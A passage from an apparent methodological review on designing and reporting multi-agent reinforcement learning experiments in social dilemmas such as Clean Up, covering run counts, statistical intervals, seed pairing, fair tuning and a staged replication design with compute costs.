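Trained agents beat random ones on both grids, so this basic check did not distinguish the two cases. The outcome depended on how a learner chose between actions it valued equally. On the larger grid, independent learners won in five of six settings when they took the first of these actions on the list and central learners chose at random. When both chose at random, central learners won in five of the six.

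The tie-breaking rule mattered because every value started at zero and most rewards were negative, which made untried actions look best. In more than half of the predators' visits on the larger grid, the action with the highest value was one they had never tried. Atif and colleagues therefore recommend measuring coverage and giving every method the same tie-breaking rule, as well as testing against random opponents.

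The small grid supports the case for exhaustive studies, but its runs were still long. Even with good coverage, the results did not converge. In the settings with unlimited stamina, new prey trained against the fixed predators survived 11 to 47 steps longer than the original prey. Training five times longer roughly doubled the gap between the methods. Not every finding carried over to the larger grid. Choosing the best joint move cut capture time by 42 per cent in one setting on the small grid but did not help in any setting on the larger one.

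Clean Up has too many possible situations to count, but a researcher can count how often enough agents clean together for apples to grow. In the *SocialJax* version, that takes at least three agents. If three agents never clean together during a short run, the agents have not experienced the benefits of cooperation, so their failure to cooperate is weak evidence about the incentives.

### Wording for a short run

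After 1 per cent of the budget, a report can safely describe an observation as a fact about the run, but not as a finding about cooperation.

| Too strong | Accurate |
|---|---|
| The agents fail to cooperate. | The agents had not begun to clean after 3 million steps. |
| Training converged. | Returns stopped changing as the learning rate reached zero. |
| Method A outperforms method B. | Both methods run correctly, but the runs are too short to rank them. |
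| The method scales to 100 agents. | A game with 100 agents ran for 500 steps without errors. |

For an invented study of inequity aversion, the full statement might read:

Seven PPO agents trained in Clean Up for 3 million steps, 1 per cent of the planned 300 million, in two runs per condition. The runs used the full study's learning-rate schedule but stopped early. Scripted players produced the intended payoffs, rewards summed correctly, and repeating a seed gave an identical trajectory. All networks received gradients, and a single learner found the best reply to each of two fixed partners. With both inequity-aversion penalties set to zero, the final weights matched those of the unmodified code. Returns in the common-reward control rose above the level scripted agents reach without cleaning. Three or more agents cleaned together in 0.2 per cent of steps. At the measured training speed,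 each full run will take about 28 hours. These runs test only the pipeline and do not show whether inequity aversion raises or lowers cooperation after full training.

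## How many independent runs does a claim need?

Multi-agent researchers often use five runs per condition. Five runs can show that a method sometimes produces cooperation, but they give only a rough idea of how often. It takes about 32 runs of each method to distinguish a 90 per cent success rate from a 60 per cent one. Even that many runs won't help if the researcher tuned one method more than the other or reports only the best results.

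### Why the run is the unit of evidence

Suppose a researcher trains seven agents together in each of five runs, then tests each run in 100 episodes. That yields 3,500 individual returns but only five independent results. The seven agents in a run learned from one another's behaviour, and all of the run's test episodes use the same final policies, so one lucky discovery early in training can raise all 700 of that run's returns.

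*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an algorithm to a subspecies of lab rat and each agent it produces to an individual rat. Timing one rat in a maze 100 times reveals little about the subspecies. Seven agents that trained together are like seven rats raised in one cage, which may share habits that rats in other cages lack.

A standard formula gives the number of independent measurements that the test episodes are worth:

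effective sample size = n · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

If a study tests five runs for 100 episodes each, and the share of the variance that comes from differences between runs (ρ) is 0.5, the 500 episodes give about as much information as 10 independent ones. Testing the same five runs for more episodes would not raise that number above 10. A researcher who treated all 500 episodes as independent would report a standard error about one-seventh of the correct size. If the agents in every run either cooperate fully or not at all, ρ is close to 1 and the effective sample size is about five.

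Testing each run more gives a more accurate measurement of that run but saves few runs. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained two types of agent, one with memory and one without, on a single-agent grid task, using 30 seeds for each. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in final success rates would take 43 seeds with one round of testing per run and 36 with three. Most of the variation came from training, and only more runs can average that out.

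### When the average describes no run

Suppose five runs end with returns of 0, 0, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,000. The average is 600, although no run ended near 600. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the average extends from −80 to 1,280, even if the game allows no return below 0 or above 1,000.

In social dilemmas, some runs of a method can end in cooperation while others fail. In the reputation model of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, some runs ended with about 80 per cent cooperation and others with none, under the same settings. A method that earns 600 in every run has the same average as one that earns 1,000 in three runs out of five and nothing in the other two, but anyone who plans to train a group only once would want to know which method they have.

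Researchers should therefore report the share of runs that cooperate, along with the return of every run. They need to set the threshold for "cooperates" before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick one that gives the conclusion they want. The threshold could be, for example, halfway between the returns of scripted defectors and scripted cooperators. If five runs have returns of 380, 420, 450, 700 and 900, four count as cooperative with a threshold of 400, but only two do with a threshold of 500.

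A score distribution makes the choice of threshold easier to check. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend plotting the share of runs that score above each possible value. In the example with returns of 0 and 1,000, that share is 60 per cent at every value from 0 up to just below 1,000, so any threshold in that range gives the same result.

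If many runs end close to the threshold, measurement noise can determine whether they pass. Reveron-Fonseca counted a task as acquired once an agent succeeded in at least 75 per cent of episodes in two consecutive tests of 32 episodes, and 26 of the 30 agents with memory acquired it. But these agents succeeded in an average of 84 per cent of episodes in the final test, not far above the threshold, and replaying the saved policies with new random choices changed the verdict for 8 of the 30. Evaluation noise accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in the verdict. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that acquired the task would take 93 seeds, compared with 11 for a 10-point difference in final success. Testing three times instead of once reduced the 93 seeds to 46, so extra test episodes are worthwhile when researchers report a yes-or-no verdict.

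### What 5, 10 and 30 runs can show

If all n runs cooperate, the exact 95 per cent interval for the true share of cooperative runs has an upper limit of 100 per cent and this lower limit:

L = 0.025^(1/n)

If this were the true share of successful runs, n successes in a row would happen 2.5 per cent of the time. The table also gives the interval when one run fails.

| Runs | All cooperate | All but one cooperate |
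|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48 to 100% | 28 to 99.5% |
| 10 | 69 to 100% | 55 to 99.7% |
| 30 | 88 to 100% | 83 to 99.9% |

Five successes out of five are compatible with a method that fails almost half the time. A method that cooperates in 60 per cent of runs has about an 8 per cent chance of succeeding in all five. Raising the lower limit on the success rate to 95 per cent takes 72 runs without a failure.

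Comparing two methods takes more runs. A common approximation for the number needed per condition, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent level, is:

n = [1.96 · √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of cooperative runs in the two conditions, and p is their average. The required n is 32 runs per condition for shares of 90 and 60 per cent, and 199 for 90 and 80 per cent. With five runs per condition, an exact test would detect the difference between 90 and 60 per cent only about 5 per cent of the time. At 28 hours per run, as in the earlier example, the 64 runs needed for that comparison would take about 75 days on one machine.

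Five runs per condition are also too few when a paper makes many comparisons. The strongest possible result is that every run of one method beats every run of the other. Ten ranked runs can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, and two of these show complete separation, so an exact two-sided rank test gives at best p = 2/252 = 0.008. A paper that compares six methods with one another makes 15 comparisons. To keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5 per cent, the Bonferroni correction requires p below 0.05/15 = 0.0033 for each comparison. Five runs per method cannot reach that threshold however large the difference, and six can reach it, with p = 0.002, only if the separation is complete.

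Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests because they reduce the evidence to a yes or no, and because readers often take a non-significant result as proof of no effect. They prefer to report the size of the difference with an interval, which is more informative, though with five runs the interval will usually be wide.

### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

Agarwal and colleagues wanted better ways to summarize results from benchmarks with many games and few runs. They ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew smaller sets of runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. The median scores varied so much between these sets that one published ranking of two algorithms may have been reversed.

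"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of scores and averages the rest. It varies less than the median and is less sensitive to outliers than the ordinary mean. In a social dilemma, however, the runs it drops may be the ones that matter most. If 5 of 20 runs end at 0 and 15 at 1,000, the interquartile mean is 1,000, the same as if no run had failed. If only 5 runs reach 1,000 and the other 15 end at 0, it is 0.

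They recommend bootstrap intervals for the uncertainty. The researcher resamples the existing runs thousands of times, allowing repeats, and recalculates the summary for each sample. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. If five runs all returned 1,000, every new sample also averages 1,000, so the interval has no width. Yet the exact interval for the share of cooperative runs extends down to 48 per cent.

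Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the bootstrap is less useful for a single task with few runs, because it assumes that the existing runs resemble the full range of possible runs. Their version resamples runs separately within each game and pools the games. With 26 games, it gave good intervals from 10 runs per game, but the intervals from three runs per game were too narrow. A paper that tests only Clean Up and Harvest gains much less from pooling because it has only two games.

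### What papers report

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) examines 75 papers published from 2016 to 2022. Most of these papers study teams with a common reward, although the sample includes the social influence paper by Jaques and colleagues.

| Practice | Papers, out of 75 |
|---|---|
| State the training time | 65 |
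| Use the same baselines in every environment | 54 |
| State the number of independent runs | 53 |
| Report a measure of spread | 49 |
| Release code | 36 |
| Use a statistical test | 1 |

Five seeds was the most common choice in the two most popular environments. Researchers typically used 10 to 20 runs in an earlier StarCraft environment, but dropped to about five after the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) appeared, perhaps because SMAC takes more computing power.

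Baseline scores were unreliable too. On the same SMAC map, papers reported very different results for QMIX, the most widely used algorithm in the sample. Different game versions and training lengths explained some of the variation, but differences remained after Gorsane and colleagues matched these and the other details the papers gave. A researcher who compares a new algorithm with a baseline score copied from an earlier paper may therefore be measuring a difference in code.

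The choice of maps could also change the ranking. In the original SMAC data, with 14 maps and five runs per map, QMIX beat a simpler algorithm called VDN. When Gorsane and colleagues kept only six of the maps, the two performed equally well and VDN learned faster.

They propose a standard protocol:

- Train each algorithm in 10 independent runs, for 2 million steps if it reuses old experience and 20 million if it does not.
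- Test it in 32 episodes every 10,000 steps, and report means with 95 per cent intervals.
- Calculate a final score from 320 episodes with the best joint policy found during training.
- Combine tasks with interquartile means and bootstrap intervals.
- Include the best published competitor, and tune every baseline with the same computing budget.
- Publish all settings, raw results and code.

Ten runs and equally tuned baselines would improve most studies of social dilemmas. The final score would not suit these studies, because it uses the best policy from any point in training. In Harvest, that could be an early policy that left apples unpicked because the agents lacked skill, and the score would hide the later collapse. Twenty million steps is also only a fifteenth of the default Clean Up budget in *SocialJax*. Gorsane and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on cooperative teams is a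 limitation.

In *How much can change in a year?*, Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023) repeated the survey with 29 papers from April to December 2022 and found that most of the problems remained. Published QMIX scores still varied widely, and a fifth of the papers did not state how they had combined results. The figure for measures of spread, probably the share of papers that reported none, fell from 33.8 to 31 per cent. However, researchers must have written many of these papers before the protocol appeared in September 2022, so the survey can't show whether the protocol changed anything. *MAGIC* (2026), which introduces a method based on agents' causal influence on one another, still reports results from five seeds, with standard deviations or shaded bands, though one paper doesn't show what the field as a whole does now.

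### Sharing seeds between conditions

Researchers can sometimes estimate an effect more precisely with the same number of runs by using the same seeds in both conditions and comparing results seed by seed. Suppose three seeds give returns of 200, 500 and 800 without a mechanism and 250, 560 and 840 with it. The returns vary widely between seeds, but the differences between conditions are similar, at 50, 60 and 40.

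Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the variance of the average difference over n shared seeds:

variance = (σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀) / n

Here σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations between seeds in the two conditions, and ρ is now the correlation between their results on the same seed. If the standard deviations are equal, pairing improves precision as much as multiplying the number of runs by 1/(1 − ρ), which is 2 at ρ = 0.5 and 10 at ρ = 0.9. Pairing doesn't change precision if ρ is zero, and reduces it if ρ is negative.

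Sharma compared runs with and without a universal basic income in a simulated economy where a government and 100 households learn together. Across 22 seeds used in both conditions, the correlations between runs with the same seed were 0.68 to 0.99 for national income and wealth inequality. When the government aimed for both high income and low inequality, basic income reduced the Gini coefficient of wealth by 0.039. Pairing the runs by seed gave an interval of −0.052 to −0.027 for this change. Ignoring the pairing gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

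A possible explanation is that the seed largely determines which of a few tax regimes the government settles into, and basic income only adjusts the outcome within that regime. Comparing runs with the same seed would also help in a social dilemma if each seed tended to produce the same outcome, cooperation or defection, in both conditions. But the correlation between conditions would be weaker if the mechanism worked by turning defecting runs into cooperative ones.

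Reveron-Fonseca also paired runs by seed, but the published spreads imply a correlation close to zero. The two agents' success rates had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points. If the paired results were unrelated, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of about 12 points, which is almost exactly what the gap's published interval implies. The agents had different networks, so the same seed could not give them the same starting weights throughout. Sharma's evidence comes from one simulator and one added policy, so researchers should measure the correlation in their own game before relying on it.

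Five seeds are too few even with pairing. If the two conditions were equivalent, all five differences would have the same sign in 2 cases out of 32, so an exact paired test that counts or flips signs can't give a p-value below 0.0625. With ten pairs, the p-value can be as low as 0.002, which is low enough to pass the correction for 15 comparisons.

### Unequal tuning and selected runs

A large number of runs can make an unfair comparison look convincing. Reveron-Fonseca's agent with memory beat the one without by 25 points, leading on 29 of 30 seeds and tying on the other. But memory also let the agent count steps, which helped because episodes had a time limit and late success earned less. In a follow-up on new maps, a memory-free agent with a network of the same size came within 3.3 points of the agent with memory once it received the time as an input. Running more seeds in the first experiment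 would only have given a more precise estimate of the misleading gap.

Tuning can create a gap just as easily. With three different learning rates, the same memory-free network scored 0.62, 0.58 and 0.12 on a measure of average success during training. A researcher who tuned only the new method and left this baseline at the worst rate would have reported a large improvement.

Trying more settings also gives a method more chances to score well by luck. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and a researcher tests each in five runs whose returns have a standard deviation of 100. The best of the 20 averages will typically be about 83 points too high. If the baseline had only one setting, the new method would appear about 83 points better even if the two methods were equally good. Giving both methods the same number of trials makes the comparison fairer, and rerunning the chosen settings on new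 seeds removes the bias from picking the highest average. Reveron-Fonseca chose learning rates on three seeds and excluded those seeds from the final comparison.

Reporting the best seeds exaggerates results even more. If a method cooperates in 40 per cent of runs, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one of five runs will cooperate. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar case on Atari. The published scores of an algorithm called CURL were calculated by taking maximum scores, and CURL appeared to beat an older algorithm, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result.

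Dropping bad runs has a similar effect. Patterson and colleagues note that animal researchers often exclude poorly performing animals because known genes cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers have no such justification and should drop outliers only with caution. In a social dilemma, a run may have a very low return because the agents failed to cooperate. Researchers should decide before training which technical faults disqualify a run, apply the same rule to every method, and report how many runs they removed from each.

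## What replication design would establish a converged result?

A convincing replication first reproduces the original finding, then extends it to larger groups and longer training, under rules the researchers wrote down beforehand. The design here tests one example, the claim that a guilt penalty leads independent learners to cooperate in Clean Up. Hughes and colleagues reported this for groups of five, and the evidence still comes mainly from their experiments. The numbers, such as 30 runs and a billion steps, are reasonable for this example and would differ for other games.

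### Four stages

| Stage | What the researchers do | When they move on |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline check | Run about 1 per cent of the planned steps | The game, learning code and logs all work as intended |
| Reproduction | Run the original code with five agents and the original settings | Returns match the published ones within a margin set beforehand |
| Reimplementation | Write new code from the paper, again for five agents | The new code gives the same verdict as the original |
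| Scaling | Train groups of 7, 14, 28 and 56 for a billion steps | Each size has a verdict |

Skipping the middle stages would make a failure hard to interpret. If guilt had no effect in a group of 56, the cause could be the group's size or a mistake in the new code.

If the original code is unavailable, the researchers have to start with the reimplementation, and they should ask the original authors for any settings the paper leaves out.

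The number of original runs limits how closely anyone can check a match. If returns vary between runs with standard deviation σ, the difference between the original average over n₀ runs and the new average over n₁ runs has this standard error:

σ · √(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

With 5 original runs and 30 new ones, the error is 0.48σ. Even infinitely many new runs would only reduce it to 0.45σ. A difference that is not statistically significant is therefore weak evidence of a match, so the researchers need a margin.

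### Filling in missing details

Papers often leave out details that affect the result. A replication of the Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma, a simulation that Joshua Epstein published in 1998, shows one way to handle this. The simulation's agents don't learn. Each one always cooperates or always defects, moves around a 30 by 30 grid, has offspring if it earns enough, and dies if its resources run out. Epstein reported that cooperators came to dominate.

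The replicators had only the published description, and their first version did not match Epstein's numbers. They then listed seven details that were unclear or that they wanted to test, such as whether dead agents disappear at once or at the end of the round. Each detail had two options, which gave 2⁷ = 128 versions. They ran every version 200 times in each of two settings.

Cooperators did well in many versions, so the broad finding held up, but the exact numbers did not. In the setting without a maximum age, the replicators found no version that matched Epstein's results. In the setting with a maximum age, six versions were statistically indistinguishable from the original, but Epstein's 30 runs were too few for a strict test. The replicators estimated that each comparison had only a 44 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the size they were looking for.

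Across the 128 versions, changing when dead agents disappear altered the results in all 64 comparisons in both settings. Changing the random number generator altered them in only 5 comparisons in one setting and 2 in the other, about as many as chance would produce.

For Clean Up, the unclear details might include whether the river starts dirty, whose move counts first when two agents want the same tile, and whether to keep runs in which one agent never learns to collect apples. Seven details with two options each would give 128 versions. Training each version 30 times would take 3,840 runs, which is too many when every run involves training neural networks. A fractional design needs only eight versions, chosen so that each option appears in four of them. With 30 runs per version, the researchers can compare 120 runs using one option with 120 using the other for every detail.

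The drawback is that the effect of one detail can look the same as the combined effect of two others. The researchers should therefore retest each seemingly important detail on its own. If guilt works in only a few versions, they should limit the claim to those versions.

### Four conditions

The scaling stage compares four kinds of group:

- **Guilt:** each agent receives its own reward minus the guilt penalty.
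- **Individual reward:** these groups show whether agents cooperate anyway.
- **Common reward:** these groups show whether agents can learn the game at this size once they have no reason to defect.
- **Guilt disabled:** the agents keep everything that came with the penalty except the penalty itself. If guilty agents can see how much the others have earned, for example, these agents can see it too.

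If agents in the last condition cooperate while agents with individual reward do not, the extra information produced the cooperation. If the mechanism adds no inputs or other components, these two conditions are the same and the researchers can drop one.

Every condition needs the same training schedule and the same amount of tuning, on seeds that the researchers don't reuse. Existing code does not guarantee this. Guo and colleagues' default Clean Up settings for *SocialJax* lower the learning rate during training for ordinary PPO but keep it constant for social value orientation. Comparing the two with those defaults would mix the effect of the reward with that of the schedule.

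### Two ways to enlarge Clean Up

The researchers can put more agents on the same map, or they can enlarge the map and its resources along with the group. The rules of the *SocialJax* version show what each choice changes. Let d be the share of river tiles that are polluted. Apples grow at the full rate α when d is at or below a lower threshold θ_r, and not at all when it is at or above an upper threshold θ_d. In between, the chance that an apple grows on an empty orchard tile in one step is:

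P = α · (θ_d − d)/(θ_d − θ_r)

If the river has R tiles, cleaning one of them lowers d by 1/R. Across A empty orchard tiles, this adds the following expected number of apples per step:

(A/R) · α/(θ_d − θ_r)

The number of extra apples produced by cleaning a river tile depends on the ratio of orchard to river, so it stays the same if both grow in proportion, but more agents share those apples on the larger map. After the first 50 steps, one more river tile becomes polluted with probability 0.5 per step, and researchers have to raise this rate in proportion to the size of the river.

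| | 7 agents, standard map | 56 agents, standard map | 56 agents, map and resources eight times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| New waste per step | 0.5 tiles | 0.5 tiles | 4 tiles |
| New waste per agent in 1,000 steps | 68 tiles | 8 tiles | 68 tiles |
| Orchard tiles per agent, compared with the standard game | Same | One eighth | Same |
| Cleaners needed before apples grow | 3 | About 3 | About 24 |
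| Cleaner's share of the apples its work adds, if all agents share equally | 1/7 | 1/56 | 1/56 |

On the standard map, cleaning becomes a small job, but there are far fewer apples per agent. On the larger map, the work and the apples per agent stay the same, but many more agents have to clean at once. If guilt fails only on the standard map, crowding is a likely cause. If it fails on both, the diluted incentive or the number of learners is a more likely cause.

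The researchers can separate those two by adding a test with 56 agents on the standard map, but with apples and waste growing eight times as fast. Willis and colleagues used this method, which keeps each cleaner's own gain roughly constant.

The larger map should be longer but not wider, with the river running alongside the orchard. The walk between the two then stays the same length, so episodes can stay at 1,000 steps. At every size, the researchers should use scripted players to check that the game is still a social dilemma.

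### Counting the training budget

*A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) offers a precedent, in fully cooperative tasks, for enlarging the game as the number of agents grows. The researchers trained groups of 2 to 128 agents to reach target locations on a grid with about 50 tiles per agent, so the grid grew from 14 by 14 for 4 agents to 80 by 80 for 128. They also lengthened episodes from 28 steps to 160 because agents had farther to go.

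They compared their own method with MAPPO, a widely used extension of PPO that trains the agents jointly with a value estimate based on the state of the whole group. Their method trains one policy to travel from any tile to any target, then uses the travel costs the policy has learned to decide which agent should go to which target. MAPPO got fewer than 70 per cent of agents to a target in groups of 8, while the new method got 99 per cent there in groups of 128.

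This does not show that cooperation scales in social dilemmas. The agents had no reason to defect, and the method relies on agents not affecting one another's movements. In Clean Up, the value of one agent's work depends on what the others do.

Researchers also need to state how they count their training budget. Pezzetti and colleagues allowed about 2 billion transitions in total at every group size, counting each step by each agent as one transition, so each agent in a larger group got less training.

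| Agents | Total transitions | Transitions per agent | Maximum rounds of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 billion | 500 million | 279,018 |
| 8 | 2 billion | 250 million | 97,656 |
| 128 | 2 billion | 16 million | 1,526 |

This way of counting is sensible for their own method, because a single policy learns from every agent's experience. It would be unfair to independent learners with separate networks, since each learns only from its own experience. The Clean Up design therefore gives every group a billion environment steps, and so a billion steps of experience for each agent, which is more than three times the *SocialJax* default.

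Learning-rate and exploration schedules also need to follow the total number of transitions. In another experiment, Pezzetti and colleagues compared training in groups of 5 and 20 agents with equal total transitions. An episode with 5 agents produces a quarter as much data as one with 20, so they stretched the smaller group's schedules over four times as many episodes.

The researchers should keep the learning rate constant and save the policies at 250 million, 500 million and 1 billion steps. Each run then gives results for three training budgets, so they can compare cooperation across group sizes at each budget. If cooperation has levelled off by 500 million steps in groups of 7 but is still rising at a billion in groups of 56, the larger groups may only be slower to learn, although a comparison at one budget would have made them look less cooperative.

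### Rules to fix in advance

A run counts as cooperative if its final return is closer to that of scripted cooperators than to that of scripted defectors, for the same size and map. The return of a common-reward group would be a poor standard because, in the *SocialJax* version of Clean Up, agents that shared only part of their rewards earned far more. The amount of cleaning would also be a poor standard, because these two groups cleaned almost equally (about 110 and 107 tiles) despite their different returns.

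To test convergence, the researchers freeze the policies from 600 million, 800 million and 1 billion steps and measure their returns. All three returns must fall on the same side of the threshold and differ by no more than a tenth of the gap between scripted defectors and cooperators. The researchers then retrain one agent that mostly cleans and one that mostly harvests, each from its current policy and from scratch, while the other agents stay frozen. Neither retrained agent may increase its return by more than a tenth of the per-agent gap. If no agent cleans, the researchers retrain two agents chosen at random.

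The retrained agents should learn from the same reward as in the original training, including guilt. Retraining them separately on their own payoff alone would show how much an agent would gain if guilt were removed from its reward.

**Number of runs.** Each condition gets 30 runs at each size and on each map.

Every run continues to 1 billion steps, regardless of its interim results. Runs that fail the convergence test continue to 2 billion steps and are tested again. Those that fail both tests count as unconverged. The researchers should not add runs because a verdict is borderline, since that raises the chance of a false confirmation.

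The rules then give one of three verdicts for each size and map:

| Verdict | Runs with guilt | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | At least 21 of 30 converge on cooperation | At most 9 of 30 cooperate under individual reward, and at most 9 with guilt disabled |
| Failed | At most 9 of 30 cooperate | At least 21 of 30 converge on cooperation under common reward |
| Undecided | Any other result | Any other result |

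Wherever the limit is 9 cooperative runs out of 30, unconverged runs count as cooperative. The limits come from the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share of cooperative runs. With 21 cooperative runs out of 30, the interval starts just above one half, and with 9 it ends just below. "Confirmed" therefore means that guilt leads to cooperation in most runs, and that cooperation occurs in fewer than half of runs without guilt.

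How researchers treat unconverged runs can change the verdict. Suppose that, of 30 runs with guilt, 18 converge on cooperation, 4 converge on defection and 8 never converge. If the researchers dropped the unconverged runs, they could report cooperation in 18 of 22 runs, or 82 per cent. But anywhere from 18 to 26 of the 30 runs might cooperate if all were run to convergence, so the result is undecided.

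The result is also undecided if guilt and common reward both fail, or if groups with individual reward already cooperate.

A mechanism that works in 80 per cent of runs has about a 94 per cent chance of reaching 21 successes at one group size, and about a 78 per cent chance of doing so at all four sizes on one map. A mechanism that works in 60 per cent of runs will usually produce an undecided result. The claim that guilt works at scale should require confirmation at every size. If guilt is confirmed with 7 and 14 agents but not with 28 or 56, the researchers can claim cooperation only for the two smaller groups.

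### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Agents that trained together may cooperate only because they have adapted to one another. The Melting Pot suite tests for this by adding agents they did not train with. Agapiou and colleagues call the agents being tested the focal population and the added agents the background population. Researchers may train the focal population in the game as much as they like before the test.

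In resident mode, the focal agents are in the majority, and the test measures whether they keep cooperating when a few newcomers join. In visitor mode, they are in the minority and have to adapt to how the other agents behave.

A contest based on this suite showed that its main score, the average return of the focal agents, can be misleading. Teams submitted agents for four games, including Clean Up (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024, *Melting Pot Contest*). The organisers tested entries from 23 teams in 51 new scenarios, with 80 episodes per submission, and 8 teams beat the best earlier baseline.

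The winning entry used hand-written rules for each game instead of learning, and it could tell teammates from strangers. Teams with high scores often left the strangers with low returns. In one scenario from a territory game, two focal agents eliminated the only stranger and then divided its land between them. The organisers concluded that they should have used several measures of welfare, and that ranking teams game by game would have stopped some from winning through a few strong games.

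The contest also provides little evidence of how reliable the training methods are, because the organisers tested particular sets of trained agents many times but did not repeat the training. A replication has to test all 30 runs.

In the Clean Up design, the strangers should include scripted agents that never clean, agents that always clean, and agents that clean only when others do, like a bot Trivedi and colleagues describe. Agents from other runs of the same condition are also useful and need no extra training. The researchers can use some strangers while developing the test, but should keep others back until the end.

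With seven players, the tests could use six trained agents and one stranger, then two trained agents and five strangers. One stranger in a group of 56 is a much weaker test, so a group that size should also be tested with eight, to keep the ratio at one in seven. The researchers should report the strangers' returns next to those of the trained agents, because the trained agents could pass the test on score by driving strangers out instead of cooperating.

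A replication could also test whether trained agents had merely memorised one map by running them on new ones. *OpenSocialJax* provides a method for this, generating new layouts and hidden rules for Clean Up and Harvest.

### What the full design would cost

Guo and colleagues report that *SocialJax* trains agents for a billion steps of Coins in under 3 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). They estimate that the same training would take about 150 hours on the same machine with Melting Pot and RLlib, a standard training library, based on measured speed rather than a completed run. Melting Pot also shows agents images, while *SocialJax* shows them a simple grid.

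Testing two conditions at four group sizes, with 30 runs per combination, requires 240 runs. At those speeds, the runs would take one machine 720 hours (a month) with *SocialJax* and 36,000 hours (about four years) with Melting Pot.

These figures are lower bounds, because Coins has only two players. Guo and colleagues found that simulating 20 agents was hardly slower than simulating the usual number, but their speed test involved no learning. Simulating a billion steps of Coins takes about 12 minutes with 1,024 games in parallel, so learning probably accounts for most of the 3 hours.

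If the cost of learning grows in proportion to the number of agents, each agent adds about 1.5 hours per billion steps:

| Agents | Hours per run |
|---|---|
| 7 | 10.5 |
| 14 | 21 |
| 28 | 42 |
| 56 | 84 |

The 240 runs would then take about 9,450 hours instead of 720. The true figure may be lower, because Guo and colleagues found that separate networks took hardly longer to train than one shared network.

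The full design has four conditions and seven combinations of size and map, because the two maps are the same for seven agents. It needs 840 runs and about 36,500 GPU-hours. Retraining single agents four times per run, for 50 million steps each time, adds about 20 per cent. With 100 GPUs, the study would take around 18 days, plus any extensions for runs that have not converged.

### A smaller design

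With a single GPU, the researchers could compare agents with guilt enabled and disabled, in groups of 7 and 28, with the map scaled to group size. Ten runs of each combination, 40 in total, would take about 1,050 hours, or six weeks, not counting any retraining.

Ten runs are enough to detect only a very reliable effect. To show that guilt works in most runs, at least 9 of the 10 must end in cooperation. A mechanism that works 80 per cent of the time would meet that threshold only 38 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent under the full design. Without common-reward groups, the researchers also could not tell whether a failure came from the temptation to defect or from a game that was too hard to learn. Testing two group sizes would show whether cooperation changes between 7 and 28 agents, but not where it breaks down, and using a single type of map would not show the effect of crowding.

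If six weeks is still too long, dropping the groups of 28 is better than shortening the training, because short runs could not support a claim about the converged result at either size. Ten long runs with seven agents could support one for that size and would take about 210 hours for both conditions together.
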